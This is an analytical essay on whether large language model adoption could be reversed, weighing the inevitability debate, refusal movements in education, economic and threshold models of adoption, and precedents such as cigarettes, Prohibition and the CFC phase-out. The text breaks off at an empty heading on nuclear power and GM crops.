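# Whether the Spread of Large Language Models Can Be Reversed, and What Reversal Would Require

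## What reversal means and who thinks it possible

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes, answers questions and carries out tasks in language or code. Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) explains that the system extrapolates from billions of documents to predict which words should follow a given phrase. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022, runs on LLMs. Within a few years LLMs had more than a billion users, and public opinion in several countries has since turned against them. Whether people want LLM use to shrink is a separate question from whether law, cost or social disapproval could now make it shrink.

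Most people use LLMs as hosted services, in which the model runs on the supplier's computers and the user reaches it through a website, an app or a button inside other software. Engineers call running a trained model inference, as opposed to training. Every request uses computing power and electricity, so a hosted service lasts only while someone pays for it, and a court or government can order the supplier to switch it off. But anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it themselves. Nobody can recall these copies, so closing every hosted service would not remove the models already on private machines.

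Executives often compare LLMs to electricity or the computer, the standard examples of a general-purpose technology. Such a technology is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions and investments around it. If LLMs are one, giving them up would also mean giving up or rebuilding whatever depends on them, and reversal would get harder each year as more is built on them.

### Four degrees of reversal

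The mildest change that people call reversal is slower growth, in which total use still rises. For example, a company might give chatbots to 5,000 more employees one year and 500 more the next.

Decline in one field or place is a stronger form of reversal. The first-year writing programme at the University of Arkansas barred its teachers from putting students' work into an LLM for feedback and from requiring students to use one, as its director recounts in Fernandes and McIntyre's *Everyone's Writing with AI (Except Me!) Episode #1 Transcript*. If teachers follow such a rule, these uses end within the programme, though LLM use elsewhere on campus may keep rising.

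Overall decline means that the world uses LLMs less than it did. If ChatGPT lost 100 million users and no rival gained them, that would be an overall decline, but if they all switched to another chatbot, the total would stay the same. Adoption has two measures, the number of users and how much each of them uses LLMs, and the first can fall while the second rises.

The last degree is near-disappearance. In the United States, almost nobody except the Amish, a religious group, still uses the horse-drawn buggy for everyday transport.

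Disputes about reversal often go wrong because the two sides have different degrees of it in mind. Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, in *Refusing Educational Technology*, defend the right of schools to keep out generative AI, which includes image generators as well as LLMs. That would be decline in one field, and they concede that the spread through society at large is "virtually impossible to stop". Lyman (2026), in *The case against generative AI*, offers more than fifty reasons to reject the technology altogether. Pointing out that AI is everywhere therefore doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, though it does bear on Lyman's hopes.

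### Opinion, use and progress

Three things move separately here: what people think of LLMs, how much they use them, and how capable the models become.

People who object to large language models may still use or support them. Shah and colleagues quote a university syllabus that accuses technology corporations of stealing the labour behind their models but encourages students to use those models because doing so may improve their assignments. Greenhalgh, in *two things that bug me about arguments that generative AI is inevitable*, reports disliking generative AI but still celebrated when the department hired an AI researcher. Growing hostility in polls is therefore weak evidence that use will fall.

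Progress in AI is also easy to confuse with its use, and the public debate of 2026 often confused the two. In September several heads of AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the most detailed plan came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies with their own badges and laptops, and that governments coordinate, including with authoritarian ones if possible. Nothing in these proposals would require anyone to use existing models less. Even a complete halt to training would leave every finished model running, and businesses could spend years finding new uses for them. Capability also doesn't guarantee use. CRN's *Cisco AI Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, said at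 a Cisco conference that year that many companies hold back because they fear autonomous agents will act unsafely, not because the models fall short.

### The levers

The measures that might reduce use, or levers, forbid it, make it more expensive or make it disreputable. The bluntest is prohibition, where a state, a school or an employer bans or blocks the service. Liability gives suppliers and professionals a reason to hold back, because they may have to pay for harm caused by a model's errors. Taxes and other charges raise the price. Refusing building permits for data centres can also raise it by limiting the supply of computing power, and opponents of AI have had some success with this. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a leading critic of the industry, cites organisers in Tucson who blocked an Amazon-affiliated data centre.

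Public purchasing matters most where the state is a large customer, as in schools. Shah and colleagues want superintendents to run small pilots before signing long contracts, and school boards to demand independent, peer-reviewed evidence of benefit. Institutional rules cover what a profession, a publisher or a workplace allows. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that union contracts have become one way to set such rules. Her best-known example is the Writers Guild of America, whose members struck for 148 days in 2023.

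Social norms don't need an authority to enforce them. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, which the National Education Policy Center republished, Bender tries to start one: "It's rude to send people synthetic text". If enough people agreed, they would think less of a writer who used a chatbot for email.

Users have ways to keep using LLMs despite any of these. They can switch supplier, get round a block (circumvention), or hide their use (concealment). Megan McIntyre, the Arkansas director, is sure that some of her students hid their use and that nobody noticed.

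### The argument over inevitability

Technology executives tend to speak of the spread as settled. *AI diffusion and infrastructure high on the agenda at Davos* (Chambers, 2026) reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, put AI in the same class as the web, mobile phones and cloud computing. At the Cisco event, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likened future demand to demand for electricity and expected people to use models constantly as they become cheaper, faster and more capable. Both have a commercial interest in the spread. Nadella also urged organisations to "ensure the diffusion happens fast", which suggests that he thinks at least its speed is uncertain.

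In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argues that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He reasons that the recipe for a powerful model is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would keep going, and nobody could force them to stop. Eight months later he was campaigning for a coordinated slowdown. This suggests that he no longer regards the attempt as pointless, though it doesn't refute his January argument, since he admits that cooperation from China will be hard to get. That argument is about building models. It applies to their use only if we also assume that people will keep wanting what the companies build.

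Critics object to the form of such claims as much as to their content. Renner, in *The sound of inevitability*, borrows the word "inevitabilism" from Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. When someone declares a future certain, preparing for it seems the only sensible course, and anyone who would prefer another future can be dismissed as out of touch with reality. The listener discusses how to adapt without ever discussing whether to. Renner hears a threat in the tone of his examples, which include the computer scientist Andrew Ng's line that "AI is the new electricity" and a remark by Ginni Rometty, a former head of IBM, that people who use AI will replace those who don't.

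Furze (2025) adds in *The Myth of Inevitable AI* that electricity and the internet look inevitable only in hindsight, after economic interests and accidents had shaped them. This is right about the form those technologies took but less helpful about their extent, since both spread very widely. Renner's analysis also has a gap, because an executive with every motive to call the spread inevitable may still be correct. Greenhalgh finds the "no going back" argument somewhat compelling, but objects that it lets people skip the question of whether the technology is good, which Greenhalgh calls moral surrender. This narrower objection holds even if the spread is inevitable.

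Evidence could settle one version of the critique, which holds that believing adoption is inevitable helps bring it about, because people adopt a tool sooner when they expect everyone else to. Maggie Fernandes, who hosts the Arkansas podcast with McIntyre, says of her fellow teachers, "If we're all teaching it, of course it's inevitable."

Bender and Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* appeared in 2025, are the best-known opponents of the claim that AI is inevitable. "AI is not inevitable", Hanna said at an event held by the research institute Data & Society. Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* (2025) describes their position as a hard line against wide implementation. Yet neither forecasts that LLMs will vanish. Mulvihill (2026), reviewing the book's last chapter in *CBR*, reports that they expect the hype to leave a "sticky" residue in the creative industries, in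 classrooms and in government. Bender's stated goal "isn't a full ban". She wants saying no to be a workable choice, and she thinks the time for it is short. Living without plastic in the United States now takes a great deal of money and effort because so many systems depend on it. She thinks AI has not reached that point, so each refusal counts for more today than it will later. McIntyre lists products that already include generative AI, from Google Docs and Gmail to Microsoft Word and Apple's phones, which shows how fast that could change.

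### Refusal as a local choice

The education researchers and writing teachers who defend refusal ask for less than their critics sometimes suppose. Shah and colleagues reject a blanket "no" and accept that total abstention will be impractical for many people. They define refusal as blocking a technology's entry to protect a place and its people, where one can reasonably expect more harm than good, and they describe three forms. In curricular refusal, teachers present not using a tool as a legitimate option. In bureaucratic refusal, people side-step an order from above. One teacher, told to attend training sponsored by an AI company, joined colleagues and university researchers to investigate whether the product solved any problem she had. Administrative refusal is open to those who control budgets.

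Writing studies, the field that teaches and researches composition in American colleges, has gone furthest in making refusal official. *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies* (Hult, 2025) quotes a guide by Jennifer Sano-Franchini, McIntyre and Fernandes that describes refusal as a conscious choice not to use generative AI "when and where we are able to do so". In March 2026 the field's professional body, the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), voted to affirm the right of students and teachers to refuse. *2026 Resolutions* (CCCC, 2026) also tells teachers not to police or punish students who use generative AI. The resolution therefore protects people who abstain but doesn't pressure anyone else to, so its effect on use depends on how many people already wanted to abstain.

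McIntyre, the director, reports that a year under the Arkansas policy brought no great influx of misconduct cases, but gives no figures for how much students used LLMs. Some colleagues think the whole approach is mistaken. Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution* shares the worries about learning and equity but argues that resistance alone cannot prepare students for workplaces that already use AI. AI in Society's *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (2026) accepts much of the refusers' case against the technology companies but objects to framing it in terms of rights.

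### Failure, prohibition and steering

Some opponents think persuasion cannot reverse the spread of large language models, but expect AI companies to fail financially and use to fall with them. Lyman calls AI a speculative bubble, financed by deceptive circular deals and built on an incredibly inefficient technology. Even if the companies fail, use may not fall, because customers of a bankrupt supplier can move to a surviving one or to an open-weight model. Use will fall only if inference from the remaining options costs more than people will pay.

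Others hold that states could stop LLMs if they chose. Amodei rejects this view but provides some of the best support for it. He writes that export controls on advanced chips "appear to mostly just work", and that they could delay authoritarian states for a few years. A government able to deny chips to a rival could presumably deny them to its own companies. He says the obstacle is the trillions of dollars a year at stake, which have made it hard to pass even simple restraints in Washington. The disagreement is therefore partly about political will and partly about whether one country's restraint would bind any other. Chip controls also do little about models that people have already downloaded.

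A last group thinks the spread can be shaped but not undone. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", meaning that people can still choose the order in which companies build things, the applications and the details of release. Prospect's columnist takes the Amish as a model. Amish elders discuss what a technology would do to family, community and spiritual life before they allow it. They accepted telephones but kept them in sheds outside the home, and some communities later tried mobile phones for use only in buggies. The same process led the Amish to reject the car, so the model is stricter than it first appears, and it relies on a religious authority that few other communities have. Shah and colleagues distrust steering because, they argue, people who promise to harness a technology for good and never consider rejecting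 it end up in practice on the same side as its promoters.

### What each position predicts

| Position | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The spread is inevitable | Total use keeps rising even where most people dislike LLMs; bans cause brief or local dips | A lasting fall in total use while models get cheaper and better |
| Inevitability hides a choice | Communities that treat non-use as normal use LLMs less than similar ones, and the gap lasts | The gap closes within a few years |
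| Refusal is legitimate | Institutions that protect refusal keep pockets of low use; the total barely moves | Their members use LLMs as much as anyone, openly or in secret |
| The business will fail on its costs | Prices rise or services close, and total use falls | Companies fail and their users move elsewhere |
| States could stop it | Use falls and stays low where a state bans LLMs and enforces the ban | Circumvention restores most of the use despite serious enforcement |
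| It can be steered, not undone | Rules change who uses LLMs and for what, while the total rises | Rules leave no mark on patterns of use, or the total falls |

Growth in total use would fit four of these six positions, so user numbers are weaker evidence than people on either side tend to assume. Comparisons between similar schools, professions or countries under different rules can distinguish between the four. If students in a programme that protects refusal used chatbots as much as everyone else, refusal would look like a weak way to reduce use, but Shah and colleagues could still maintain that a school has the right to say no, because the case for refusal is also partly ethical.

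## Why people adopt a technology and what would make them stop

Each of these positions assumes something about why people use LLMs and how much trouble or expense would make them stop. Economists usually treat such a choice as a comparison of gains and costs. In the simplest version, a person keeps using an LLM for a task as long as

benefit over the next best method > price + (chance of detection × sanction) + social cost

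The next best method may be doing the task by hand, using older software or paying someone else. The sanction is the penalty for breaking a rule, such as a fine or a failed course, and is weighted by the chance of getting caught. The social cost is the esteem, trust or pay that a user loses when others disapprove. Each lever affects one or more of the terms on the right: taxes affect the price, bans affect the sanction, norms affect the social cost, and liability affects either the price or the sanction.

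The treatment of sanctions follows the economist Gary Becker (1974), who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people break a rule when they gain more by doing so than by using the same time and resources elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder, and it requires no special criminal motive. A student who uses a forbidden chatbot and one who doesn't may want the same things and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose.

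### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an office worker saves $20 of labour by drafting a report with an LLM that costs $0.10 to run. If the price rises a hundredfold, to $10, the worker keeps using it. If a rule also bans the model, with a 1% chance of detection and a $500 penalty, the expected penalty is $5. The total cost is then $15, and the worker still keeps using it. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $25, and the worker stops even at the original $0.10 price.

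Two measures that would each fail alone can succeed together. At the original price, the worker stops once the chance of detection passes about 4%, but at a hundred times that price, 2% is enough. Disapproval from colleagues can also make the worker stop when the remaining benefit of using the model is only a few dollars.

How much an LLM is worth to a user depends heavily on the next best method. If a good template would save $15 of the same labour, the LLM is worth only $5 more than the template, and the hundredfold price rise ends its use. If the next best method is another company's LLM, this one may be worth only a few cents more, so a charge on one supplier would mostly lead users to switch to another.

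Bulk output is much easier to stop. Suppose a website operator generates a million articles, each of which earns 0.3 cents in advertising and costs 0.1 cents to produce. An added charge of half a cent per article would turn the operator's $2,000 profit into a $3,000 loss, but the office worker would never notice it. Higher prices remove the least valuable output first, including much of what people call slop. The volume of generated text could therefore fall sharply with little change in the number of users.

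Under the inequality, a 5% chance of a $100 fine deters as much as a 1% chance of a $500 fine, but real offenders may respond to the two differently. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that raising the chance of conviction deters more than raising the punishment. That would make sense if offenders like risk, because they would then mind the 1% chance of a $500 fine less. If the same is true of LLM users, harsh penalties will not make up for poor detection.

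Detection also costs money, and in Becker's model the cost rises with the number of offences that end in conviction. Catching 5% of offenders means 50 cases if there are 1,000 offenders and 50,000 if there are a million. An authority that can afford 50 cases can deter a rare practice, but a million offenders would each face a risk of only 0.005%. A ban is therefore easier to enforce before a technology spreads. It also gets easier to enforce as use falls, so a ban backed by a large effort at the start might need less effort later.

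### How a norm tips

The benefits and costs of using an LLM also depend on how many other people use one. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled such choices by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for that person.

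Granovetter's main example is a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as more people join. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and the riot grows until it includes everyone. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". On this reasoning, heavy use of LLMs doesn't show that most people are glad to use them.

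People could give up LLMs through the same process. In a hypothetical office of 100 people, ten refuse to use LLMs whatever anyone else does, 60 will refuse once at least 40 people in the office do, and 30 will always use them. Left alone, the office stays at ten refusers. Suppose management bans LLMs for a month and 40 people comply. When the ban ends, those 40 are enough for the group of 60 to refuse, so the office settles at 70 refusers. If only 39 had complied, it would have gone back to ten. A temporary push in either direction can therefore have a lasting effect, even if nobody's preferences change.

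This requires that people can change their minds, which Granovetter's basic model leaves out. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people leave as well as join, and add a little randomness to each decision. Even after everyone has joined, someone may leave by chance, which makes the next departure more likely. They also found that the riot example exaggerates how much depends on a single person. With some randomness, a crowd can get past a missing threshold, and the result more closely reflects how strongly its members want to act. So a widely shared wish to stop using LLMs would matter more than Granovetter's two crowds suggest, and it wouldn't need a perfect chain of people to set it off.

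*Shaping new norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2024) reviews laboratory results in which a committed minority of about 25% could overturn an established convention, and modelling suggested that a smaller minority might be enough. But the participants were playing a naming game, in which players try to agree on what to call something, and a player loses nothing by changing the name once the others have changed it. The office worker who gives up an LLM loses $20 a task, so turning people against LLMs probably takes a larger minority, and for some uses no minority may be large enough. Baronchelli adds that new norms can appear suddenly, with few early signs, and that the winning norm need not be the best one. A sudden change could help opponents of AI, but it could also work against them.

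Thresholds matter little when people act for their own reasons. Granovetter, borrowing an example from Max Weber, notes that pedestrians who open their umbrellas at the same moment are mostly responding to the rain. A programmer at home who asks a chatbot to find a bug is likewise mostly responding to the bug. The threshold model better fits the use of AI for essays, emails and illustrations, because other people see them and judge whoever made them.

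Another difficulty is that people can respond only to what they see. Granovetter describes a village in which women who adopt family planning keep it secret, so neighbours who would have followed them never learn that enough others have begun. Concealed LLM use can slow the growth of use in the same way. But concealment also protects existing users from social pressure. In the invented office, the 60 people in the middle might respond to disapproval by using LLMs secretly. Everyone would then see 70 refusers, although only ten had stopped. People can avoid a social penalty for using AI by hiding their use as well as by stopping, and hiding is often easier. Baronchelli notes that when journals ask authors to declare their use of ChatGPT, compliance is hard to verify.

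People may also hide their reluctance by staying silent. Granovetter cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys didn't think it was right to commit crimes and didn't particularly want to, but they couldn't say so without losing status. If employees of a company that promotes AI feel the same way about using chatbots, a few open refusals could have a large effect.

### Why leaving is harder than staying out

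So far the inequality is the same for someone who has never used an LLM and someone who has relied on one for three years. Suppose that learning to use the model for the $20 task takes effort worth $5 per task, and that going back to the old method would also take $5 per task. Costs above $15 then keep newcomers out, but only costs above $25 drive existing users away. A measure that raised costs to $18 would stop growth, but existing users would stay.

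Economists call the strong form of this "lock-in", and their favourite example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, who helped invent the typewriter in the 1860s, rearranged its keys to stop the typebars from jamming, which led to the QWERTY layout. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs that avoided jamming altogether were appearing. Instructors then began teaching touch typing on QWERTY. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

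David gives three causes: the parts of a system have to fit together, here the keyboard and the typist's memory; the system becomes cheaper for each user as more people adopt it; and some of the investment is hard to undo. By the 1890s manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new one, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

Users can switch LLM suppliers with little retraining because every chatbot accepts ordinary language. Going back to work without any LLM may be much harder. If a company has let its translators go, or its junior staff never learned to write a report, its best alternative to the LLM has become worse. Using the LLM for a task might then save $35 where it once saved $20, even though the model is no better. This could make reversal harder every year, but only where the old skills disappear.

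Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, models lock-in mathematically. Two technologies, A and B, compete, and each becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it. Some people initially prefer A and others B. Chance decides which pulls ahead early on, and after a certain point everyone chooses the leader. In a table of payoffs in Puffert's *Path dependence*, when 90 people have adopted A and 30 have adopted B, those who originally preferred B get 17 from A and 13 from B. A charge of 3 on A would change nobody's choice. A charge of 5 would move this group back to B, but those who originally preferred A, who get 19 from A and 11 from B, would stay with A. Although a larger charge may still work, Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that such an outcome is "not easy to change by standard tax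 or subsidy policies".

Everyone in Arthur's model must choose technology A or B, because he assumes that nobody can do without working machinery. The model therefore explains why one technology beats another, but is little help in judging whether people could give up both. It applies to LLMs and older methods only if the older methods also improve with use and get worse with neglect.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of lock-in theory, doubt that inferior technologies survive for long when people can foresee a better outcome and coordinate to reach it. By Puffert's account, they showed that the evidence that a rival keyboard was much faster came from dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Defenders of the theory reply that people can rarely foresee how new technologies will turn out. If people keep using LLMs after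 a price rise, that alone would not show that they are locked in, because they may simply find them useful.

Expectations can strengthen lock-in. David points out that one system may win merely because buyers expect it to. This gives theoretical support to critics who think that talk of inevitability helps cause adoption. Expectations can also weaken lock-in, since companies that expected a ban or a steep price rise would build less around LLMs.

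What companies build around a general-purpose technology matters most. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, the economists who gave the idea its standard form in the 1990s, stressed that such a technology prompts other inventions, which make further improvements to it more valuable. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models productivity as growing slowly or even falling until enough of these complementary inputs exist, and then growing quickly. If LLMs follow this pattern, they will be easiest to abandon during the first phase, when people have spent a great deal and gained little. Later, people would also have to write off the software, training and reorganised offices that depend on the models.

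Even a failed attempt at adoption can make later adoption easier. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models AI in health care, where the cost of full use falls permanently once adoption passes a certain level, even if adoption later drops. In the model, most starting points lead to a stable state in which everyone uses the system partially, and doctors' norms against using it reinforce that state. A hostile profession might therefore settle at low use rather than zero. This result depends on the model's assumptions and may not hold for a profession with different incentives.

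### Competition

When one company gives up a useful tool, its rivals may gain. Suppose two advertising agencies each earn $10 million a year if neither uses LLMs. If only one uses them, it earns $14 million and the other earns $4 million. If both do, they cut their prices to compete and earn $8 million each. Each agency earns more by using LLMs whatever the other does, but both earn less when both use them than when neither does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A $5 million penalty for using LLMs would make both agencies stop if it applied to both. If it applied to only one, that agency would stop and its rival would earn $14 million.

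In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked 993 American parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for a teenage child. To encourage honest answers, parents received the subscription if their figure exceeded a randomly drawn sum, and the sum itself if it did not. They gave a figure for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average figure was more than 60% higher in the 80% case than in the 20% case.

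The researchers had also told about half of the parents that students with a semester's access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when tested without it. These parents came to think that AI harmed such skills, but they would still pay about as much for it as the other parents. However, 57% of them preferred a world in which no students used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. Information alone therefore does little to reduce individual demand, though it may help build a majority for a ban.

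These figures also suggest that a fall in use would by itself reduce parents' demand for AI but not end it. With a fifth of teenagers using AI, parents would still pay roughly three-fifths of what they would pay with four-fifths using it, so peer pressure accounts for only part of demand. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports that 20% of the parents who supported a ban but allowed AI mentioned fear of falling behind, while more than 70% of parents said that AI would help their children in the short run. However, parents were answering about hypothetical levels of use, and nobody has yet observed how their demand responds to a real fall.

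*Product market traps in social media* (The Hamilton Project, 2026) reports that college students would have wanted $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it, but the TikTok users among them would on average have paid $24 for the whole campus to lose it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a product market trap, in which active users would rather the product did not exist. LLMs are less of a trap than social media because they can save a person an hour even if nobody else uses them.

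Widespread use may also cause harm later. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a situation in which people keep delegating tasks to AI because each of them benefits now, while their output enters the training data and makes later models less accurate and less varied. A large enough decline in quality would reduce the benefit of using the models without any deliberate intervention. The severity would depend on how much generated text feeds back into training, and so far models have kept improving.

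*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how people check AI output as a prisoner's dilemma, but presents no data. Each person saves effort by accepting the output unchecked, but when everyone does so, shared standards of evidence fall. Hila expects institutional norms to work better than individual resolve, and cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups coordinate more easily and large ones need some form of compulsion. If Olson is right, a joint refusal to use language models could last in a union or a small profession but not in a national market.

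No authority can compel a state to join a ban or fine it for declining, so states have to rely on treaties, trade measures or export controls. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states has this structure, and it applies to the use of models better in some areas than in others. An exporter that gave up LLMs while its foreign competitors kept using them could lose business, and an army in the same position could lose more. But other countries would gain nothing if one country's residents stopped asking chatbots for recipes.

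The two-player game also leaves out differences between the players. Granovetter objected that such a game can represent a crowd only if everyone in the crowd has the same preferences. Some agencies may have clients who pay extra for work made by people, and those agencies profit from abstaining even when their rivals use LLMs. If both agencies earned more when both used LLMs than when neither did, neither would want a joint ban.

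### When a lever should work

The theory gives five conditions that make an intervention more likely to reduce use. Each can be tested against past technologies and what has happened to LLMs so far.

To give up language models, people need good substitutes. Where older software or a colleague does the job nearly as well, a modest price or penalty should be enough to make people go back to the older method. A rival chatbot is also a good substitute, so a fall in one supplier's sales is poor evidence by itself that people are abandoning the technology.

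Sanctions and disapproval work only when somebody notices the use, so they should reduce LLM use more in a supervised exam than in homework, and more in a published illustration than in private notes. If people report less use in surveys but records of actual use show no decline, sanctions and disapproval have led people to hide their use.

Reversal is easier when a technology has few suppliers, because an authority can tax, sue or close a handful of companies with far less effort than it would need to watch millions of users. Open-weight models make this approach less effective because people can run them themselves. Restrictions on suppliers should therefore most affect people who lack the hardware or skill to do so.

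For people to stop using LLMs, the private benefit they get from them has to be low. Charges would probably end bulk output worth a fraction of a cent per item long before they affected work that saves somebody an hour. This condition becomes harder to meet as models improve or as people lose the skills that LLMs replaced.

A measure to reduce the use of large language models needs to apply widely. Restricting one school or company mostly moves use elsewhere, whereas a rule that binds all competitors removes the advantage of continuing while others stop. The rule also has to cover the people whose behavior others watch, or the norm will not change. A measure that fails in one town could still succeed across a continent, so a failed local ban is only weak evidence against a general one.

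## Past technologies that were restricted or abandoned

Governments have restricted several products that people already used heavily, so history offers a partial check on the theory's five conditions.

### Cigarettes

In the mid-1960s, 42% of American adults smoked cigarettes. In 2025 only 9% did, according to government survey data cited in the Associated Press article *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). The United States never banned cigarettes, but federal, state and local authorities taxed them, advertised against them and barred them from more and more indoor places, while smoking in public slowly lost respectability.

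*Taking Stock of Tobacco Control Program and Policy Science and Impact* (Farrelly, Chaloupka and colleagues, 2017) reports that the smoking rate fell 60% between 1965 and 2014, while consumption per head fell 69%. The people who still smoked were therefore probably smoking less as well.

The strictest American smoking laws came late. According to the *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*, a computer model of American smoking, restaurant bans covered less than 1% of the country before 2002 and 77% by 2014, while bar bans rose from zero in 2000 to 65% by 2014. The smoking rate had already roughly halved by 2002. Farrelly and colleagues credit public education and changing norms with helping to bring about the taxes and bans. Once smokers were a minority, bans also had to be enforced against fewer people and angered fewer voters.

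Higher prices mostly affected the young. The average price of a pack, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.75 in 1993 to $6.60 in 2019. The model assumes that a 10% price rise cuts smoking by 6% among people aged 14 to 17 but by only 1% among those aged 35 to 64. Cigarette taxes therefore work much like the hypothetical charge that kept newcomers away from LLMs but didn't make existing users stop. Total use still falls, but over decades, as smokers quit or die. The American Cancer Society's *Tobacco Use* gives a youth smoking rate of 1.4% in 2025, yet 25 million adults still smoke.

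Indoor smoking bans seem to have had a modest direct effect. The model assumes that a well-enforced ban in every workplace reduces the number of smokers by 6%. England's smoking rate fell much further, from 24% in 2007, when its indoor ban began, to 14% in 2018, but other policies and the existing trend probably account for much of that. *Perceived non-smoking norms and motivation to stop smoking, quit attempts, and cessation* gives these English figures. It also cites strong evidence that smokers are more likely to try to quit if they know someone who has, and that connected groups tend to quit together, a pattern that Granovetter's thresholds would also produce.

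Many smokers switched to another source of nicotine. Between 2017 and 2023, the number of American adults who smoked only cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by 7.2 million, according to ASHE's *CDC: Adult smoking hits 60-year low*. The American Hospital Association's *Cigarette smoking rate drops to record low 9.9%* adds that 18.8% of adults still used some tobacco product in 2024. That is still less than half the share who smoked cigarettes in the 1960s, so tens of millions of people gave up tobacco or never started.

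Cigarettes are an encouraging precedent for opponents of LLMs because smoking has declined for sixty years without a ban on cigarettes. But people who quit smoking become healthier, save money, and don't fall behind competitors who still smoke, whereas an office worker who gives up a chatbot may fall behind colleagues who keep using one.

### Alcohol under Prohibition

The United States tried to curb drinking all at once, rather than over decades as with cigarettes. From January 1920 to December 1933, the Constitution prohibited making, selling or transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. There are no sales figures for illegal alcohol, so economists estimate consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then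 rose to 60–70% of that level over the next several years. Repeal made almost no immediate difference, and drinking took about another decade to return to its level before Prohibition.

Drinking probably rebounded during Prohibition because sellers and customers got better at evading the law. Its slow recovery after repeal is harder to explain. Some people may have lost the habit, and the Depression left many with less money for alcohol.

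Later estimates of Prohibition's effect are much smaller. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that it had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that constitutional prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by about 10–20%, while state bans had a minimal impact.

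Part of the gap arises because cirrhosis deaths had begun to fall before 1920, perhaps partly due to earlier federal measures against alcohol. Comparing the 1920s with the years before the war therefore overstates Prohibition's effect. Cirrhosis deaths also mainly reflect heavy drinking, and heavy drinkers may have been the least willing to stop. Prohibition probably reduced drinking, but by much less than the initial 70% fall implies.

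Miron suggests that Prohibition may not have made alcohol much more expensive, because illegal sellers could avoid taxes and regulations cheaply. Illegally supplying copies of an open-weight LLM would be even easier, since each copy costs almost nothing, but running a large model takes expensive hardware.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The most complete reversal was that of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and expanded plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later to phase it out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The UN Environment Programme estimates that countries have eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

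Almost every condition favoured the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the Montreal Protocol. A small number of chemical companies made most of the supply. Members of the treaty agreed not to trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which removed most of the gain from refusing to join, and rich countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Manufacturers also had substitutes, and refrigerator owners noticed little difference. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so members amended the treaty in 2016 to phase those down too.

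The ban on CFCs was also easier to enforce because monitoring stations can detect the gases far from the factories that release them. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had started to rise, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again. No equivalent instrument can detect a language model running on somebody's computer.

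### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

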